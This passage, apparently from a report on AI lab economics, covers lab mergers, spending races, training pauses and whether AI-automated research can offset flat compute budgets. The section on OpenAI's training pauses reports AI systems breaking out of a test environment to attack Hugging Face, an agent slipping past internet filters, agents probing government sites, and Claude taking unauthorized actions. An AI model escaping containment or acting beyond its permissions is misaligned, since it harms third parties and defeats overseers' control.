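The leaders' protection would weaken if their budgets stopped growing. Followers with growing budgets would close the gap in compute. Even followers that stayed four months behind would gain, because four months of slower progress makes a smaller difference in ability. Customers would then have less reason to pay extra for the best model, and investors would have less reason to fund the next one, which could slow the growth of compute further.

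Leading labs could make copying harder by keeping their best models in-house or offering them only to chosen customers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released some models to selected partners first, though for safety reasons. A lab that restricts access for long gives up much of the income meant to pay for the model.

### Fewer and larger companies

Merging would let labs stop duplicating infrastructure and experiments. Martens extrapolated the cost of one company's AI infrastructure to as much as $500 billion by 2030 and warned that at least half a dozen companies might each build their own. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, and since they keep many results secret, they presumably repeat one another's failed experiments.

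Merging two equal labs would double the compute available for their largest training run. When a lab's compute is growing fourfold a year, that equals six months of growth. If budgets were flat and compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, it would equal about two years of growth. Merging is therefore much more attractive in a slowdown than in a boom. But it is a one-time gain, like pooling chips in a government project, and cannot be repeated once no labs are left to merge.

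Arrow's argument against merging is that a company without close rivals gains less from innovating, because its new products would mostly replace its own profits. There is little evidence from real industries. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study that found substantially more innovation after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. They also cite Kang's study of American cartels, which found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors broke them up. Kang attributes this to the cartels' extra profits, which made research easier to finance.

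Both results could apply to AI at different times. While investors are generous, labs are limited mostly by chips and power, and a merger would mainly remove a competitor that other labs have reason to outspend. If investors became cautious, lack of money would limit research, and two struggling labs might achieve more together than apart. Some duplicated work is also useful, because separate labs end up trying rival methods, as the wartime research office did on purpose.

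### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It was still delaying its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI admitted that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the compute being monitored. Even if this overhead applied to all of OpenAI's compute, a company whose compute grows fourfold a year would make up the loss in about seven weeks.

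Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join OpenAI's pause at first. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that the safeguards in its 186-page risk report made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) later reported that Anthropic had paused parts of its work after incidents of its own and had resumed most of it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September (Fortune, 2026).

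On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, gives October 1 as the end of the pause. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running throughout, and that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability.

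A leading company can stop some of its most important work while rivals continue. OpenAI did so twice in three months, and in November its newest model still roughly tied Anthropic's for the top of Epoch AI's index. But the two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, about half the time a typical model spends in the lead. They followed embarrassing security failures and did not affect OpenAI's income from customers. They also concerned how OpenAI used its compute, and the August statement mentions no plan to buy less of it. Cutting spending for a year would be a far bigger risk, which no leading lab has taken.

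Competition also gave AI companies reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused training. He also thought that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown. Executives might well call for one if each would like to slow down but not alone. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

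### When every company expects to lose money

Competition is most likely to keep spending high when each company would lose money by building the next model but lose more by letting a rival build it alone. In the invented example below, two labs decide each year whether to build. Each year's model costs 2.35 times as much as the last and brings in twice the total income, which the labs share equally if both build. The value of the business a lab would lose by dropping out alone also doubles each year.

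| Result for one lab, in billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the new model | 10 | 23.5 | 55 | 130 |
| Both labs build | −3 | −9.5 | −27 | −74 |
| It stops and its rival builds | −8 | −16 | −32 | −64 |
| It builds and its rival stops | +4 | +4.5 | +1 | −18 |

For the first three years, each lab does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each loses about $40 billion. In the fourth year, each does better by stopping, whatever the other does, so both stop. Competition keeps them spending on models that lose money only until the cost of staying in exceeds what they would lose by leaving. If income and the threatened business grew as fast as the cost, each lab would still do better by building in the fourth year, and the race could continue.

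In practice, the race could end earlier because a lab also needs someone to cover the $40 billion, and investors may refuse even if managers fear a rival enough to spend it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no large older business to support them, so they would probably run short before Google or Meta. The independent labs also have the most to lose by stopping, and they may spend most heavily just before the money runs out, like the laggards facing bankruptcy in the Spanish study.

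Competitive pressure also depends more on a company's position relative to its rivals than on its pace. A lab that wants to keep up has to match its rivals' spending, whether that spending is doubling every year or flat. If lenders became cautious and every company's budget levelled off at the same time, no company would fall behind and the pressure to spend more would ease.

If one lab dropped out, the others would gain its customers, and perhaps its researchers and its chips at a low price. That would make the next model easier to afford, but with one fewer rival they would also be under less pressure to build it. In the example, a lab left alone in year 3 could just about cover its costs. Building in year 4 would lose it $18 billion, and it would have no reason to build without a rival threatening its business.

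## Whether AI research done by AI can replace the lost growth

Earlier technology surges slowed once they lost people and funding. Wartime scientists went back to their universities, and NASA's spending more than halved in the decade after its peak. Unlike radar, AI systems already do some of the work of improving their own technology. If their share of that work kept growing, a lab with a flat budget could have more research labour every year without hiring anyone.

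In Nesov's scenario, compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 3.55 once budgets stop rising. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods have added a factor of about 3.5 a year. To make up for the slower growth in compute, methods would have to improve almost ninefold a year, or 1.7 times as many doublings a year as before.

### Computers that design chips

Computers have helped engineers design newer computers for decades. Engineers drew much of Intel's first microprocessor by hand around 1970. It had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. The H100's designers wrote code describing what the chip should do, and software turned most of that code into a layout and checked it for errors. Faster chips run such software faster, so each generation makes the next easier to design.

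Chip progress did not speed up when software took over layout and checking. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, while the industry hired more engineers and paid for ever more expensive factories. People still chose what to build, and factories still had to make it. Design software may well have kept the pace from falling, but budgets were rising at the same time, so the history of chips cannot show whether such a loop would sustain progress on flat budgets.

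Unlike a better chip, a better training method needs no new factory, and AI agents can take on more kinds of research work than chip-layout software could. The early gains were small. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, shortened the training of language models by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025).

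### The condition for speeding up

Software-only acceleration would work as a loop on a fixed stock of chips:

1. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
2. Those researchers find further improvements faster.
3. The improvements let the chips run still more researchers.

Whitfill and Wu describe the loop with nearly the same equation that Whitfill and colleagues later used for algorithmic progress:

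dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is still the efficiency of the algorithms, and β still sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. R is research effort, which now combines experimental compute with human or AI labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

Suppose for now that AI does all the research and that the research needs only labour. Let λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and suppose that efficiency has just doubled over 12 months. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, who together do twice as much work. The next doubling requires 1.4 times as much work as the last, so it takes 8.5 months.

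If λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers get through only 1.4 times as much work, because they often repeat one another. If β = 1 as well, the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and with both effects it takes 17 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if λ = 1 and β = 0.5 | Time taken if λ = 0.5 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 17 months |
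| 3 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| 5 | 3 months | 48 months |

Progress speeds up only if λ/β is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. It yields two doublings in the faster case and half a doubling in the slower one. In the faster case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within the first three and a half years, which is impossible, so some other limit would take over before then.

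Nobody knows whether λ/β for AI research is above or below 1. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.95 for OpenAI, but for experimental compute, not labour. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work by Erdil and colleagues, who thought a value above 1 was possible but found mixed evidence from different fields.

### Waiting for experiments

AI systems that do research also have to test their ideas, which uses compute. If a lab has a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same chips, most of the researchers will soon be waiting for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that the researchers also run on chips, so a lab with a fixed stock has to choose between running more researchers and running more experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly forecasts that the trend towards a system that designs its own successor will continue only "given enough compute".

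Extra researchers could partly make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning more from small ones. How far they could do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A high σ means that either can easily replace the other, while a σ near zero means that research needs both in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

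The table gives the rise in research effort when AI labour multiplies and compute stays fixed, if both start with equal weight.

| AI labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |

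With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would only double research effort. Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for the loop:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the one already given, λ/β above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ/β has to be high enough that multiplying it by labour's weight in research still gives more than 1.
- If σ is below 1, progress speeds up without limit only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. A fixed team of human researchers could then set off the same explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

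### Why the estimates of substitution conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the labs raised their compute per researcher by a larger percentage than the change in relative prices. This implies that σ is above 1. They estimated it at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

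The estimate treats every unit of compute alike, but labs may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the ones they plan to release. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. Training runs grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages took a shrinking share of spending. A company that spends a growing share on something as it becomes more expensive probably has no good replacement for it. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

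The data are not enough to show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations of four companies. Pay is partly inferred from job advertisements, and the headcounts mix researchers with other staff. The weakest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore fixed by assumption, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which accounts for some of that equation's very close fit. One variant of the later forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes almost the reverse ratio.

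The experiments version also assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting how a large model will behave from tests on small ones. If a lab could learn as much from experiments a thousandth the size, it could run a thousand times as many. An AI that steadily improved at this would loosen the limit without new chips.

### Holding the pace without an explosion

AI could replace the lost growth without progress accelerating forever. Forecasters often use a formula that assumes a σ of 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses one in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, Whitfill and Wu's condition implies that progress would accelerate without limit only if λ/β were above 1.8.

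Below that threshold, the feedback loop still amplifies whatever growth remains. Suppose AI does all the research and a flat budget buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. Better chips allow more experiments and more AI researchers. Those researchers improve the methods, which allows still more researchers. Each round of improvement is smaller than the last, so progress settles at a steady rate.

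| λ/β | Result on flat budgets |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | About 40% of the old pace |
| 1.4 | The old pace |
| Above 1.8 | Ever faster progress, until something else limits it |

At 0.95, AI researchers would improve on the 27% that remains under Nesov's flat budgets when experimental compute is the only input to research, but progress would still be far below the old pace. These results assume complete automation and a σ of 1. The main evidence for that value of σ is that it lies between two estimates that can't both be right.

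### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detail on how much research its agents do. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in its research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. These figures measure use, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything of value. Staff complained to interviewers about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

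Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from better choices of task instead of better agents.

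AI agents' success rates vary widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. This unevenness matters because a project needs all its parts. If a fifth of the work still needs people, doing the rest instantly speeds up the project at most fivefold.

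*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of improvement. One lets AI do more of the tasks it can already do, and the other reduces the set of tasks that only people can do. Because research needs both sets of tasks, adding more AI labour to the tasks AI can already do soon stops helping. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which would be a further limit.

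People at OpenAI still make most of the judgements. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of what agents wrote between January and August, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. For GPT-6 Astra, staff credited people with the ideas they discussed, but they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

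OpenAI also asked 101 staff how many colleagues they would give up to have the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By Tadepalli's formula, that speeds up software progress by about a third. To replace the growth lost to flat budgets, researchers would have to be about 2.7 times as productive at first, and more each year as ideas got harder to find. The staff were guessing about an imaginary trade, so their answers are weak evidence for the exact size of the productivity gain.

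There are signs that OpenAI's experiments already have to wait for chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August it restricted work on its most advanced class of model, and the reinforcement learning compute for that class fell by 59% within a week. Researchers shifted compute equal to about 85% of the drop to other models, so they evidently had other work ready to run, though OpenAI does not report how useful it was. Experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but OpenAI's compute had grown a great deal as well, so we cannot tell from the record what agents would achieve on a fixed supply.

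### Signs of faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic measures the share of its research that Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. Anthropic weights each task by the time a person would need and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Such a share doesn't show whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure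 fell to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. If so, nearly all of the change came from better methods, and an overall speed-up of about 1.4 would be just enough to hold the old pace after budgets levelled off. The estimate for Anthropic is well above that, while the estimate for all developers only just reaches it. But the old pace would hold only if methods kept improving as quickly once experimental compute stopped growing fast.

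Tadepalli doubts that AI research done by AI would replace the lost growth. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent speed-up. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In his formula, four times as much labour speeds up software progress 2.1-fold, while four times as much of both labour and compute speeds it up fourfold. After allowing for the extra compute, he puts AI's own share of the speed-up below half. Flat budgets would remove the rest of the speed-up.

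Forecasters also disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, named after Anthropic's Mythos model, puts the figure at about five times and reports that another group's model implies about eight. Anthropic's estimate implied roughly 40 times. Labs could therefore agree on how much agents help each researcher and still disagree on how much agents help overall progress.

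*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year at the time, so a shortage of experiments was unlikely. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life". Scores on well-defined tasks can also rise faster for reasons other than AI-led research. Epoch AI found such an acceleration in 2024, well before agents led much research.

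### Google's two accounts

Google reached a quite different conclusion in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components. Decrypt reported that month that Google's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and greater organisational investment.

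On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing abilities and credited it for a faster release schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people.

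Both accounts could be true. Release dates show how quickly a company finishes and ships models, which can speed up while the best model improves at the same rate. AI's help could also have grown in the weeks between the two statements. Or it could have been important all along without raising the pace, by making up for ideas getting harder to find, much as design software may have done for chips. Google's index could not distinguish that from AI having no effect, especially while Google's compute was growing. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it compares measurements over time, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of new products to a newspaper.

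### Faster chips, data centres and power plants

AI might also ease the shortage of compute by helping people build hardware faster or more cheaply. Cheaper hardware would let a flat budget buy more compute each year. But if a data centre only opens a year early, the lab gets that compute sooner, though its budget still buys the same amount each year. Faster building could therefore restore growth only where slow construction was limiting a lab that had money to spend.

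Cheaper compute would help for longer. If AI improved chip design and manufacturing enough to raise price-performance by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.4, the compute available on a flat budget would double every 18 months instead of every two years. But for compute to keep growing 3.55 times a year on a flat budget, each year would have to bring nearly four years of normal chip progress.

AI can most easily speed up desk work such as design, permit applications, scheduling and troubleshooting. If these tasks took eight months of a two-year data-centre project and AI finished them instantly, 16 months of construction and installation would remain. AI cannot speed up a government office that reviews permits by hand, or a sole supplier such as ASML that is already making machines as fast as it can.

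Chip factories also face delays in testing changes. AI could suggest machine settings that yield more working chips per wafer, in existing factories as well as new ones. But a wafer takes months to pass through an advanced factory, so engineers must wait that long to see a change's full effect. At the usual lead time, a new factory begun in 2028 would open in 2032 or 2033, unless AI could also do much of the physical work, which would first require building large numbers of capable robots.
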